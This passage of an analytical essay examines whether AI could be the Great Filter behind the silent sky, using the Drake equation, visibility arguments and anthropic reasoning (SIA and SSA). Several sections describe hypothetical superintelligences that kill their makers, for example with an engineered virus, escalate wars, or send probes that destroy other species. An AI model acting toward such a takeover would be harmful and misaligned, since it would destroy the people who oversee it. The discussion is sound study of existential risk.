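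Ivliev questions whether expansion would be visible. Surveys for waste heat can rule out civilisations that use most of a galaxy's starlight, but not small, efficient outposts. Hanson and colleagues accept that expansion could be slower than they estimate if the changes it caused were subtle. In their model, slower expansion would not delay the aliens' arrival, because the timing is calculated from today's date. If the aliens travel at half the speed, they must start half as far away.

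The newest version avoids hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes that each galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching something that spreads without limit, such as self-replicating probes. With launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and probes travelling at 10% of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full to 99.9% full.

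Kipping shows how few launches would fill the universe, but not that any have happened. If launches are much rarer than one per billion galaxies, most of the universe is still empty.

### Empty for a billion years or for ever

An empty galaxy, as defined at the start, must stay empty for ever. As with new species on Earth, if expanding civilisations arise in the Milky Way at a constant rate of *g* per billion years, the chance that none appears in *T* billion years is e^(−*gT*).

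| Expanding civilisations per billion years | None in 1 billion years | None in 50 billion years | None in 10 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 95% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 99.999% | 99.95% | 90% |

If only stars like the Sun can support intelligent life, new civilisations will become rare once the galaxy stops making such stars, and 50 billion years is a reasonable guess for *T*. But red dwarfs can last up to 20 trillion years. If they can support intelligence, the galaxy could be almost certain to fill up eventually, even if it is almost certain to stay empty for the next billion years.

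Civilisations from other galaxies have much less time to reach ours, because the expansion of the universe is carrying most of those galaxies away. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that by about 150 billion years after the Big Bang, nobody will be able to travel between galaxies that gravity does not hold together. After that, only a civilisation from the Milky Way or its close neighbours could fill our galaxy.

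A civilisation that set out from Earth today at almost the speed of light could reach only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Likewise, a civilisation setting out today could reach us only if it started within that region, which contains about 40 billion galaxies by Hanson and colleagues' count. We should expect no visitors from there only if expanding civilisations are rarer than about one per 40 billion galaxies, or one per 5 billion if they travel at half the speed of light. This threshold is rough because it leaves out civilisations that set out long ago from farther away and those that have not yet set out.

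The Milky Way could also stay empty in a universe full of civilisations if none of them could cross between galaxies. The typical distance between galaxies is about ten times their size. Before adding any evidence from searches, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 14% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way but not in the observable universe.

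## Does the silent sky show that civilisations die out without successors?

Astronomers have looked for alien technology for more than 60 years and found none. Some writers take this as evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and several now name AI as the most likely cause. If they are right, we should expect to destroy ourselves too. Whether they are right depends on how many civilisations have existed and what their machines did after their builders died.

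### An AI deadline for every civilisation

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, gives the fullest version of the case in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early in their history. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or centuries. AI is mainly a problem of computation, but spaceflight also needs a lot of energy, new materials and ways of keeping bodies alive. A civilisation would therefore develop its most dangerous technology while all its members still lived on one planet.

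Garrett describes two ways this could end badly. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons, and the AI might escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended, leading to a nuclear war that destroys both people and AI. Or a superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. He suggests that civilisations that use radio therefore last only 100 to 200 years.

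He then puts that lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors together as 0.1 and gives the three biological and technological ones another 0.1, which he calls optimistic:

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*

The galaxy would then contain one or two broadcasting civilisations at a time, so it would be unsurprising that radio telescopes have detected no broadcasts.

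This explains the lack of radio signals but not the lack of settlers, because *N* counts only the civilisations broadcasting now. On the same figures, a new civilisation appears every hundred years on average, or 50 million over the past 5 billion years. Any of them could have launched self-replicating probes, and even slow probes would have crossed the galaxy long ago. Even if each civilisation had only about a 1 in 72 million chance of spreading, there would still be an even chance that at least one had done so.

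Garrett could avoid this by using smaller numbers for the biological factors, as he notes biologists often do. If those factors multiplied to 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 0.1, we should expect only 0.05 civilisations in 5 billion years. But then the galaxy would be silent because civilisations had almost never arisen, and we wouldn't need AI to explain the silence.

### Ruling out the other causes

Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. His *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. At the lower figure, a species that needed 1,000 years to reach the stars would have about a 1% chance of dying out from natural causes first, which is far too low to stop nearly every civilisation.

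Bailey thinks that a species has time to respond to climate change, and that nuclear weapons are hard to make and the governments that own them fear retaliation. AI worries him more because it is spreading quickly and nobody fully understands how it works. He compares it to a second intelligent species sharing the planet, and points out that the Neanderthals did badly when modern humans arrived. He also argues from instrumental convergence that AIs would compete with their makers for resources.

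Bailey argues by elimination, but he too easily dismisses one of the strongest explanations for the silent sky, which is that life or intelligence is rare. He rejects it because it would make Earth special, and he thinks we should assume that Earth is typical. But people could only ever find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unusual that planet was.

Bailey's use of instrumental convergence also weakens his conclusion, because such an AI would have no obvious reason to stop once its makers were dead. He partly accepts this, and suggests that alien AIs may already be moving through space and killing any biological species that reveals itself. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) discuss the same idea as "deadly probes". They trace it to a 1983 paper by the astronomer David Brin and report that it fits all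 the evidence so far.

If deadly probes exist, the sky is silent because one civilisation's machines spread and killed everyone else, and the galaxy would not be empty. Our survival is some evidence against this idea, since humanity has been leaking radio waves into space for about a century, and a probe already in our solar system would have had plenty of time to act. A probe a few dozen light years away might still be on its way.

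### Why a killer AI should be visible

The main objection to blaming AI for the silence is that a misaligned superintelligence should itself be visible, and this objection is older than either paper. EA Forum's *Great Filter* credits it to the researcher Katja Grace, who wrote about it in November 2010, and also points to a post Robin Hanson published the day before. Thrasymachus (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, quotes Hanson's version: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". "Unfriendly AI", or UFAI, was then the usual name for misaligned AI.

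The Great Filter is meant to explain why we see no expanding civilisations. An AI that kills its makers and then settles other stars is itself an expanding civilisation, so it has got through the filter. If this had happened often, we would see stars that AIs had altered, or an AI would have reached Earth and we would not be here.

Thrasymachus concludes that two common fears conflict. Anyone confident that most of the filter lies ahead of us must think that nearly all civilisations at our stage end without producing an expanding AI, which means such an AI can't be the main danger. To be confident that it is the main danger, they would have to think that very few civilisations have ever reached our stage. Armstrong (2014) argues in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* that the filter must stop civilisations before they can build AI, so either it is already behind us or AI is very difficult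 to build. Progress in AI since 2014 has made the second option harder to believe.

The objection is a good one, but it applies only to AIs that survive and spread, not to those that die with their makers or survive without spreading.

| What happens to a civilisation | Does it leave a successor? | Does anything spread? |
|---|---|---|
| It dies in a war or plague before it builds self-sufficient AI | No, unless another species evolves | No |
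| Its AI kills everyone and then loses power | No, unless another species evolves | No |
| Its AI outlives it and stays at home | Yes | No |
| Its AI outlives it and settles other stars | Yes | Yes |
| Its people survive and never leave | It doesn't need one | No |

Only the fourth row conflicts with a silent sky. The other four would look much the same through a telescope, so silence alone cannot show which of them is common.

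The objection applies to Garrett's superintelligence with a virus, at least as he describes it, but not to his nuclear war, which belongs in the first or second row. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would still need its makers, and says a "post-biological" civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence for a filter. But a filter that kills only the makers would leave the machines to fill the galaxy, and he never explains what stops them.

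Wilman and colleagues make a related criticism. They agree that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but they call it "a more speculative matter" whether it would also threaten itself. They add that other self-inflicted disasters could make civilisations just as short-lived, so Garrett's estimate of *N* is not evidence that AI in particular is the cause.

### Every civilisation has to fail

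In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech suggested ways a civilisation could fail to produce anything visible, and made up a probability for each. These were a 20% chance that weapons would destroy the biosphere and leave AIs unable to recover, a 5% chance that a rushed AI takeover would destroy both sides, and a 2% chance that the surviving AIs would stay quiet. Only the quiet AIs would be an intelligent successor, so on these figures a civilisation has a 25% chance of ending without one and a 27% chance of producing nothing visible.

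These risks are large for any single civilisation but far too small to explain a silent galaxy. If each of *n* civilisations independently fails with probability *q*, the chance that they all fail is *qⁿ*, as with scattered groups of survivors. If *q* is 27%, that chance is 7% for two civilisations and about 2 in a million for ten. If there have been 1,000 civilisations, each would need a 99.93% chance of failing for the galaxy to have a 50% chance of being silent.

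Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, uses the same reasoning against several popular candidates. He argues that global warming, his best-known example, might kill 100 million civilisations in every billion, or even 900 million, but could not possibly kill 999,999,999, because some would reach space before they ruined their planets. Even a death rate of 999,999,999 in a billion would leave only a 37% chance of silence if there had been a billion civilisations. Nick Bostrom had earlier made the same point about asteroids and supervolcanoes, which some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid. He thought that dangers arising from technological discovery, including AI, were better candidates.

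Could mutual destruction by AI be that reliable? A civilisation is exposed to it from the time when an AI, or weapons designed with one, could kill everyone until the time when machines can run without people. If this period lasts *W* years and the catastrophe strikes at a constant rate of *h* per year, the chance that it strikes before the period ends is

1 − e^(−*hW*)

A failure rate of 99.93% over 20 years requires a risk of about 30% every year. With Garrett's 50 million civilisations, the risk would have to be about 60% every year. These risks are enormous, but less absurd than the overall failure rates make them seem, because a steady danger leaves very few survivors if it lasts long enough.

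But the period would not last 20 years everywhere. It could be very short for some civilisations, because they might build capable robots long before they had dangerous AI. With a 30% risk of extinction each year, a civilisation exposed for only one year would have a 70% chance of surviving. If just 1% of civilisations were like that, about seven in every 1,000 would survive by this route alone, and any of them could fill the galaxy.

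A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a similar doubt about filters that destroy civilisations just before they develop AI. Civilisations probably make discoveries in different orders, so a technology could destroy all of them at that point only if almost all of them discovered it directly before superintelligence.

### Differences between civilisations and shared causes

Treating all civilisations as equally likely to fail makes silence look a little more probable than it should. Suppose there have been ten civilisations, five with a 50% chance each of failing and five with a 90% chance each. If all ten had faced the average risk of 70%, the chance of silence would be 2.8%. With the actual mixture it is 0.5⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 1.8%, because the five safer civilisations lower the chance of silence by more than the five riskier ones raise it. For a given average risk, known differences between civilisations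 always reduce the chance that all of them fail.

Uncertainty about a shared rate has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that all ten civilisations face the same risk, and that we don't know whether it is 50% or 90%. The chance of silence is 0.1% if the risk is 50% and 35% if it is 90%, or 17% on average. The average risk is still 70%, but the outcomes are now linked, because if one civilisation is likely to fail, so are the rest.

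Someone with no idea what the common failure rate is might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that all *n* civilisations fail is then the average of *qⁿ* over that range:

∫₀¹ *qⁿ* d*q* = 1/(*n* + 1)

| Civilisations so far | Chance of silence if each has a 27% chance of failing | Failure rate needed for an even chance of silence | Chance of silence if any common failure rate is equally likely |
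|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 93.3% | 9% |
| 100 | About 10⁻⁵⁷ | 99.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | About 10⁻⁵⁶⁹ | 99.93% | 0.1% |
| 50 million | Effectively zero | 99.9999986% | 1 in 50 million |

The last column shows why Leech's percentages should not be multiplied together across 1,000 civilisations. They are guesses about a danger that other civilisations may share, so a guess that is too low for one is probably too low for all. But even if we knew nothing about the rate, the chance that all 1,000 would be silent would be one in a thousand.

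A filter that stops every civilisation would have to depend on something that is the same everywhere, most obviously the laws of physics. Commenters on Thrasymachus's post suggested two such filters. In the first, every advancing civilisation eventually runs a certain experiment that unexpectedly wrecks its planet, killing people and machines alike and leaving no successor. In the second, the smallest self-sustaining industry is too big to fit into a starship. Civilisations would then spread only as far as spare parts from home could reach them, but their machines could survive for billions of years around a single star.

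Nobody has evidence for either the spare-parts limit or the fatal experiment, but the spare-parts limit requires less speculation. It needs only an engineering problem that nobody can solve, and engineers already have no idea how to fit the chip industry into a spacecraft, whereas the experiment needs an unknown law of nature that makes it fatal. AI accidents seem a weaker explanation than either, because they depend on how each civilisation builds its machines. Near-universal failure to spread is therefore easier to explain if successors are stuck at home than if they are dead.

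It would also cast doubt on the remedies Garrett recommends, which are strict regulation of AI and settlements on other planets, so that a disaster on one would not reach the others. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted on the EA Forum, argues that if nearly every civilisation has failed, any precaution we think of has probably failed too, because many of them will have tried it. Only a strategy that almost no other civilisation had thought of could give us much hope. This argument applies only if many civilisations really have failed. If we are the first technological civilisation in the galaxy, nobody has tested Garrett's remedies, and they may work well.

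### Expansion too fast to see

Several commenters on Thrasymachus's post defended AI as an explanation for the silent sky in a different way, suggesting that AIs may spread so fast that nobody sees them coming.

Suppose an AI at a distance *d* starts to expand towards us at speed *v*. The first light from the expansion reaches us after *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and the first probe arrives after *d*/*v*. The time between them, which is all the warning we would get, is

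*d*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

If *v* is close to *c*, the warning is very short and there are few places from which anyone could see the expansion before the probes arrive. After a time *t*, the light has filled a sphere of radius *ct* and the probes have filled one of radius *vt*, so the share of the larger sphere that the probes have not yet reached is 1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

| Speed of expansion | Warning at a distance of 100,000 light years | Share of places the light has reached but the probes have not |
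|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 88% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.3% |

Even an AI travelling from the far side of the galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would give us only about 100 years of warning. One commenter suggested that a civilisation might become superintelligent less than 200 years after it first became detectable. Its radio signals would then reach us at most 300 years before its probes did, and we would be very unlikely to be looking during that period.

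*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post from 2023, considers the extreme case of AIs that travel faster than light, which known physics does not allow. The formula then gives a negative number, meaning that the probes would arrive before we saw any sign of them.

The reply is that the formula deals only with an AI that is on its way now. Fast expansion explains why we don't see anyone coming, but not why nobody has already arrived. The galaxy has billions of stars that are billions of years older than the Sun, so civilisations around them could have started expanding long before there were people on Earth. If such expansions had begun once every billion years on average over the past 5 billion years, the chance that none had begun would be only 0.7%. Their speed hardly matters, since even probes travelling at 10% of light speed would cross the galaxy in a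 tiny fraction of that time.

Defenders answer that we were bound to find ourselves in a place that no AI had reached, because we could not exist anywhere else. Another commenter replied that in a galaxy where AIs spread, nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have arisen before the expansion began, much earlier than ours. Who is right depends on how we should treat our own existence as evidence.

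Braking is also a practical difficulty. A fission rocket would have to be heavier than a billion Suns to stop a 30-gram machine travelling at 99.9% of light speed, according to Armstrong and Sandberg's formula. The commenters suggested other brakes, including the magnetic fields of planets and a small black hole flying ahead of the probe, but one pointed out that a magnetic field pushes a charged object sideways without slowing it down.

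The defence works better between galaxies, because the distances are so great that many expansions could be under way without having reached us. Hanson and colleagues rely on the same effect in their model of grabby aliens. But expanding civilisations are also extremely rare in that model, so it does not support the idea that many civilisations have died out in our galaxy.

### What searches have ruled out

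Astronomers look for technosignatures, which are effects of technology that a telescope could detect. These include narrow-band radio signals, laser pulses, giant structures that pass in front of stars, and waste heat from very large industries. Garrett lists searches that found nothing, including the Breakthrough Listen project's search of 1,327 nearby stars, about one in every 190 million stars in the Milky Way.

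Garrett acknowledges that such searches can detect little. If other young civilisations leak radio waves as weakly as we do, those signals would be extremely hard to detect even from the nearest stars. Stronger beams, such as those from military radar, could be detectable over interstellar distances, but only if a telescope were pointing the right way at the right time. Large radio dishes cover a very small patch of sky at once. He thinks that if the galaxy has only a handful of civilisations, astronomers would need to watch nearly the whole sky, which is far beyond present instruments.

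The radio silence would be no more surprising if civilisations were much more common than Garrett thinks. A commenter on Armstrong's post calculated that if the galaxy had 10,000 civilisations using radio, each would on average have a cube of space 900 light years across to itself, with millions of stars in it. We could easily have missed them all. The lack of radio signals is therefore weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

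Searches for very large engineering projects are more informative. A Dyson swarm would glow in the infrared, and a galaxy full of them would be visible from other galaxies. Garrett takes the absence of such signs to mean that civilisations on this scale are extremely rare or do not exist. This absence is strong evidence against the existence of AIs that consume everything they can reach, but not against the small outposts that Ivliev describes.

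Civilisations that stay on their home planets could also be hard to detect. Wilman and colleagues note that if humanity's energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, it would start to heat the planet directly by 2250. But a stable population several times larger than today's could live well on the energy from solar panels covering less than a tenth of Earth's land. If most civilisations stabilise like this, or if those that try to expand across the galaxy exhaust their resources and collapse, the sky could stay silent without any of them dying out on the way to other stars.

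The best evidence against past expansion through the Milky Way is that nobody has taken apart the solar system's asteroids or surrounded the Sun with energy collectors. This rules out settlers who wanted our raw materials, but not a small dormant probe, since astronomers haven't searched the asteroids closely enough to find one.

### Too rare or too short-lived?

The sky could be silent because few civilisations ever arise, or because many arise and almost none spread. A simple comparison suggests the first is more likely. Suppose we start with equal confidence that the galaxy has had no other civilisations and that it has had 1,000. If there have been none, silence is certain. If there have been 1,000, all with the same unknown chance of failing to spread, and we treat every value of that chance as equally likely, the probability of silence is 1 in 1,001. Having seen no one, we should then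 put the probability that the 1,000 existed at about 0.1%.

That result changes a good deal if we allow for a universal cause. Suppose we had assigned a 10% chance that something stops every civilisation, and otherwise treated all failure rates as equally likely. The chance that the 1,000 civilisations existed would then fall from 50% to about 9%. If they did exist, we could be 99% sure that something had stopped them all.

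The silent sky makes it more likely that civilisations are rare. It makes a universal barrier more likely only if we assume that civilisations are common. The silence is weak evidence that civilisations die out, and even weaker evidence that they do so without successors, because a barrier that confined every machine civilisation to its own star would explain the silence equally well.

Even a small part of the filter would greatly reduce our chance of spreading to other stars if it lay in our future. Hanson (2010) notes in *Beware future filters* that none of the more than 10²⁰ stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds of a star producing one by a factor of at least 10²⁰. If a tenth of the filter, measured on a logarithmic scale, lies ahead of us, it cuts our odds by a factor of 10², and our chance of ever spreading is below 1%. This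 is not a 99% chance of extinction, because Hanson also counts the possibility that our descendants always choose to prevent expansion and always succeed.

Finding life elsewhere would help distinguish between the explanations. If life is common but technology is not, at least part of the filter comes after life begins. Bostrom has written that he hopes Mars is sterile, for the same reason that Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would be bad news. Microbes would be only mildly bad news, since complex cells or intelligence might still be the hard part. LessWrong's *Great Filter* points out that independently evolved complex life on a nearby planet would be much worse, because far fewer of the steps behind us could then explain the silence.

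Telescopes might also find the remains of a civilisation. Bailey says, as do Wilman and colleagues, that finding alien AI with no sign of its builders would support the idea that AI is the filter. But working machines would be successors, so they would be evidence that a civilisation was replaced, not that it died out without a successor. A planet with industrial gases in its air and no other sign of activity would be better evidence of that. If those gases last 5,000 years on average after the factories stop, and most civilisations make them, Garrett's figures imply that about 50 such planets exist in the Milky Way at any time.

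## What does the fact that we exist add to the evidence?

We have found no signs of other civilisations, which is evidence against the galaxy having had many. Our own existence might be evidence that it has, since a civilisation like ours is more likely to arise if such civilisations are common. But a large enough universe would probably produce one somewhere even if they were very rare, and its members would inevitably find that they existed, so our existence may not be evidence of this. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. That most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us can be unlikely under one argument and almost certain under the other.

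### Two rules for treating yourself as evidence

*The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) uses an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, but you cannot yet see your number. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

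Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you should weight each possible world by the number of observers in your situation it contains. The tails world has 100 times as many people who might be you, so the chance of tails is 99%. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself in. That group has observers in it whichever way the coin falls, so the chance of tails stays at 50%.

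Now suppose you learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. Under SSA, the chance of tails falls to 1%. Under SIA, the new evidence cancels the earlier increase, so the chance of tails returns to 50%.

If the room numbers stand for the order in which people are born, this becomes the *doomsday argument*. In a species with a vast future, almost everyone would live later than we do, so under SSA our being born so early is evidence that its future is short. SIA cancels that argument too.

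Both rules have awkward consequences. Suppose two theories of physics fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Under SIA, a "presumptuous philosopher" could declare that theory about a trillion times as likely as the other and tell physicists that they don't need an experiment to decide between them. *Noonday argument* raises the opposite objection to SSA, that penalising theories in proportion to how many distinguishable observers they contain leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world.

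### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) builds a new doomsday argument from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which had seemed to protect against such arguments. Grace's model has three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. In every world, one planet reaches the last stage and a filter stops the other two, at a point that differs between worlds.

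| Where the filter is | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If we count everyone at every stage, SIA gives the three worlds weights of 3, 5 and 7. We also know that we are at the middle stage, which changes the weights to 1, 1 and 3. Together, these steps raise the chance that the filter lies ahead of us from a third to 60%, and it would rise much further with a realistic number of planets.

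SIA can overturn even a strong prior belief. In one possible world, a civilisation reaches our stage in only one galaxy out of every thousand. In another, every galaxy produces a thousand such civilisations, but all of them fail before they spread. The skies are equally empty in both, but the second world has a million times as many civilisations like ours. Someone who began 99% sure of the first world would, under SIA, end up 99.99% sure of the second. They would still favour the first only if they had initially given the second less than about a one in a million chance.

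SIA also changes the earlier comparison between a galaxy that has produced no other civilisations and one that has produced 1,000. Silence cut the probability that we live in the second from 50% to 0.1%, or to 9% if something might stop every civilisation. In that galaxy, 1,001 civilisations have reached our stage, including ours, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,001. This raises the 0.1% to 50% and the 9% to 99%.

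Let *p* be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and *q* the chance that such a civilisation expands. Empty skies imply that the product *pq* is tiny, but they don't show which of the two is small. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a large *p*, which requires a small *q*.

This explains why SIA can cancel one doomsday argument and strengthen another. The older argument compares worlds that have the same number of people in our position but different numbers of later people, while Grace's compares worlds with different numbers of people in our position. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, also by Grace, explains that in the second comparison both rules favor the worlds with more people in our position.

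One critic objected that SIA also favours worlds with no filter, in which civilisations are common but have all appeared too recently to have spread. That is possible, but very unlikely unless something held nearly all of them back until about the same time. If civilisations had arisen steadily over 5 billion years and took 10 million years to cross the galaxy, each would have only a 0.2% chance of being recent enough.

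Grace's argument would be stronger if microbes could travel between stars inside rocks. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that the universe could have a billion times as many civilisations if such journeys are possible, so SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that they are. Life would then be common in our galaxy even if it rarely began from scratch, which would remove one of the easiest ways to place the filter in our past.

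### Which endings become more likely

SIA raises the probability of only those kinds of doom that lead to no visible expansion into space. An AI that killed its makers and settled the galaxy would count as an expansion, so the visibility objection rules it out as the usual fate of civilisations.

The example below uses invented starting probabilities and assumes that "common" means a million times as many civilisations as "rare".

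| World | At the start | After seeing an empty sky | After applying SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 80% | 89% | Under 0.001% |
| Common, and they or their AIs expand visibly | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Common, but they die out and leave no machines | 4% | 4.4% | 40% |
| Common, but they or their machines stay at home | 6% | 6.7% | 60% |

SIA makes it much more likely that we will die out without a successor, through a plague, a nuclear war or an AI that destroys itself along with its makers. It also makes it much more likely that Earth's civilisation will stay at home, because of a permanent ban on leaving or because its machines cannot leave. Both probabilities rise by the same factor, because civilisations at our stage are equally common in both cases. SIA therefore raises the chance that nothing from Earth will ever spread, but gives no reason to think that this will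 be because Earth has no successor.

### How much of the filter would have to be ahead?

Robin Hanson calculated in 2010 that if a tenth of the filter lay ahead of us, our chance of expanding would be below 1%. More generally, if a share *s* of a one-in-10²⁰ filter lies ahead of us, our chance is at most 10^(−20*s*).

| Share of the filter still ahead | Our chance of expanding, at most |
|---|---|
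| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10 billion |

Suppose someone thinks the share of the filter that is still ahead, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They start with a 10% chance that at least nine-tenths of the filter is ahead. SIA multiplies the weight of each share by 10^(20*s), which raises that chance to 99%. Grace gives a more extreme case, in which someone is almost certain that future filters cut the odds by no more than a factor of ten, and allows only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is ahead. Under SIA, even that person should become fairly confident that half of the filter is ahead.

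Xu and Shulman point out that if civilisations had arisen almost everywhere, we would have noticed some nearby ones. SIA therefore favours the highest *p* that wouldn't make an apparently empty galaxy very surprising.

Hanson wrote that Grace's argument had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk. He set aside AIs that leave a visible mark and listed other dangers that might form a future filter: engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, hostile aliens, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and slowly spreading swarms of self-copying machines. Each seemed unlikely to him, and he concluded that either the whole filter is behind us or some danger, perhaps one not on the list, is far worse than it looks.

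He also doubted that these disasters would stop other primates from evolving intelligence again. This is a serious problem for any late filter, which has to stop every technological species a planet produces, not just the first. Hanson accepted Grace's reasoning but still thought that almost all of the filter was most likely in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

### When two warnings are better than one

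A late filter and an expansionist AI are both frightening, but the economist James Miller points out that we cannot meet both, because an AI that spreads has passed the filter. An AI that dies with its makers is compatible with a late filter, and could itself be the filter.

*When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) builds Bayesian models of this situation and concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic about our long-term survival than convincing evidence for only one.

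This can happen if both warnings might come from the same mistake. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Miller's paper. Suppose there is a 60% chance that neither danger is real, a 20% chance of a late filter and a 20% chance of an expansionist AI, and that either danger would be fatal. There is a 90% chance that our methods of judging such dangers are good, meaning they produce warnings for 95% of real dangers and 5% of unreal ones. There is a 10% chance that the methods are alarmist, meaning they produce a warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real.

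| Warnings received | Chance that our methods are alarmist | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 97% |
| One | 5% | 16% |
| Both | 81% | 50% |

A single warning is probably correct, but two cannot both be. If we receive a second, the most likely explanation is that our methods exaggerate the risk, and our chance of survival recovers to 50%. If we were certain that the methods were good, the second warning would instead cut our chance of survival from 14% to 7%.

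The arguments for the two dangers have little in common, since worries about AI come mostly from computer science and worries about a late filter come mostly from astronomy and probability theory. A mistake in one argument need not affect the other, so this effect is probably weak in practice.

Evidence for a second danger can also raise our estimated chance of survival if that danger is easier to survive than the first. Suppose the starting probabilities are the same, but a late filter is always fatal and an expansionist AI is fatal only half the time. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if there is a late filter would lower our estimated chance of survival to 15%. Equally strong evidence for an expansionist AI would then raise it to 30%, because it would make a late filter less likely. With only the evidence for the AI, the estimate would be 54%.

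### SSA and the choice of reference class

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, tests whether her conclusion depends on the choice of rule by applying SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning. The last of these weights each world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. It usually gives similar answers to SIA, since a larger population makes it more likely that someone has them. Grace says that at most one of the three rules can be correct, but finds that all of them tend to raise the estimated risk of extinction. SIA and full non-indexical conditioning do so reliably, while the result under SSA can vary.

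*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* explains that the result under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) depends on who is in the reference class. If the class includes people who live after the dangers ahead, SSA favours large future filters, because these reduce the number of later people compared with us. If the class includes creatures from before our stage, SSA favours small filters between their stage and ours.

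The table uses Grace's three worlds to show the size of the difference. It gives the chance that the filter lies ahead, starting from a prior probability of one third. The second column of results uses a million planets instead of three, one of which still reaches the last stage. The third also assumes that the expanding civilisation has a trillion times as many people as a planet at our stage.

| Rule and reference class | Three planets | A million planets | A million planets and a vast future population |
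|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 60% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| SSA, all three stages | 45% | 60% | Over 99.99% |
| SSA, our stage and the later one | 43% | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| SSA, our stage and the earlier one | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can lead to a conclusion as pessimistic as that of the self-indication assumption (SIA), but only if the reference class includes the inhabitants of a settled galaxy. Someone who compares themselves only with people at our stage of development learns nothing about the Great Filter from the fact that they exist. There is no generally accepted way to choose the reference class.

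### What if we are in a simulation?

Xu and Shulman argue that SIA does not support Grace's conclusion, because she counts only people on ordinary planets. An expanding civilisation might run computer simulations of earlier history, and people inside them would see the same empty sky as we do. If these simulations contained a trillion times as many people in our apparent position per galaxy as ordinary planets could support, SIA would favour a world with expansion and simulations over one with a late filter by a trillion to one.

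SIA would then favour whatever number of civilisations turned the most matter into computers. About one expanding civilisation in each region that one could reach would be enough, so SIA would give no further support to a late filter. We would conclude that we are almost certainly simulated, and have no strong view about filters in the world outside the simulation. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA, but they argue that someone who accepts one astonishing conclusion from it can't consistently reject the other.

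The reply is less reassuring than it seems. Critics note that if we assume we are *not* simulated, simulated people no longer affect the reasoning and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, our prospects may be no better. Simulating one planet takes far less computing power than simulating a settled galaxy, so most simulations would probably stop before their inhabitants spread.

Thomas (2021) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, in *Simulation Expectation*. But *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning should be especially ready to resist that conclusion.

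### Estimates for the rest of the universe

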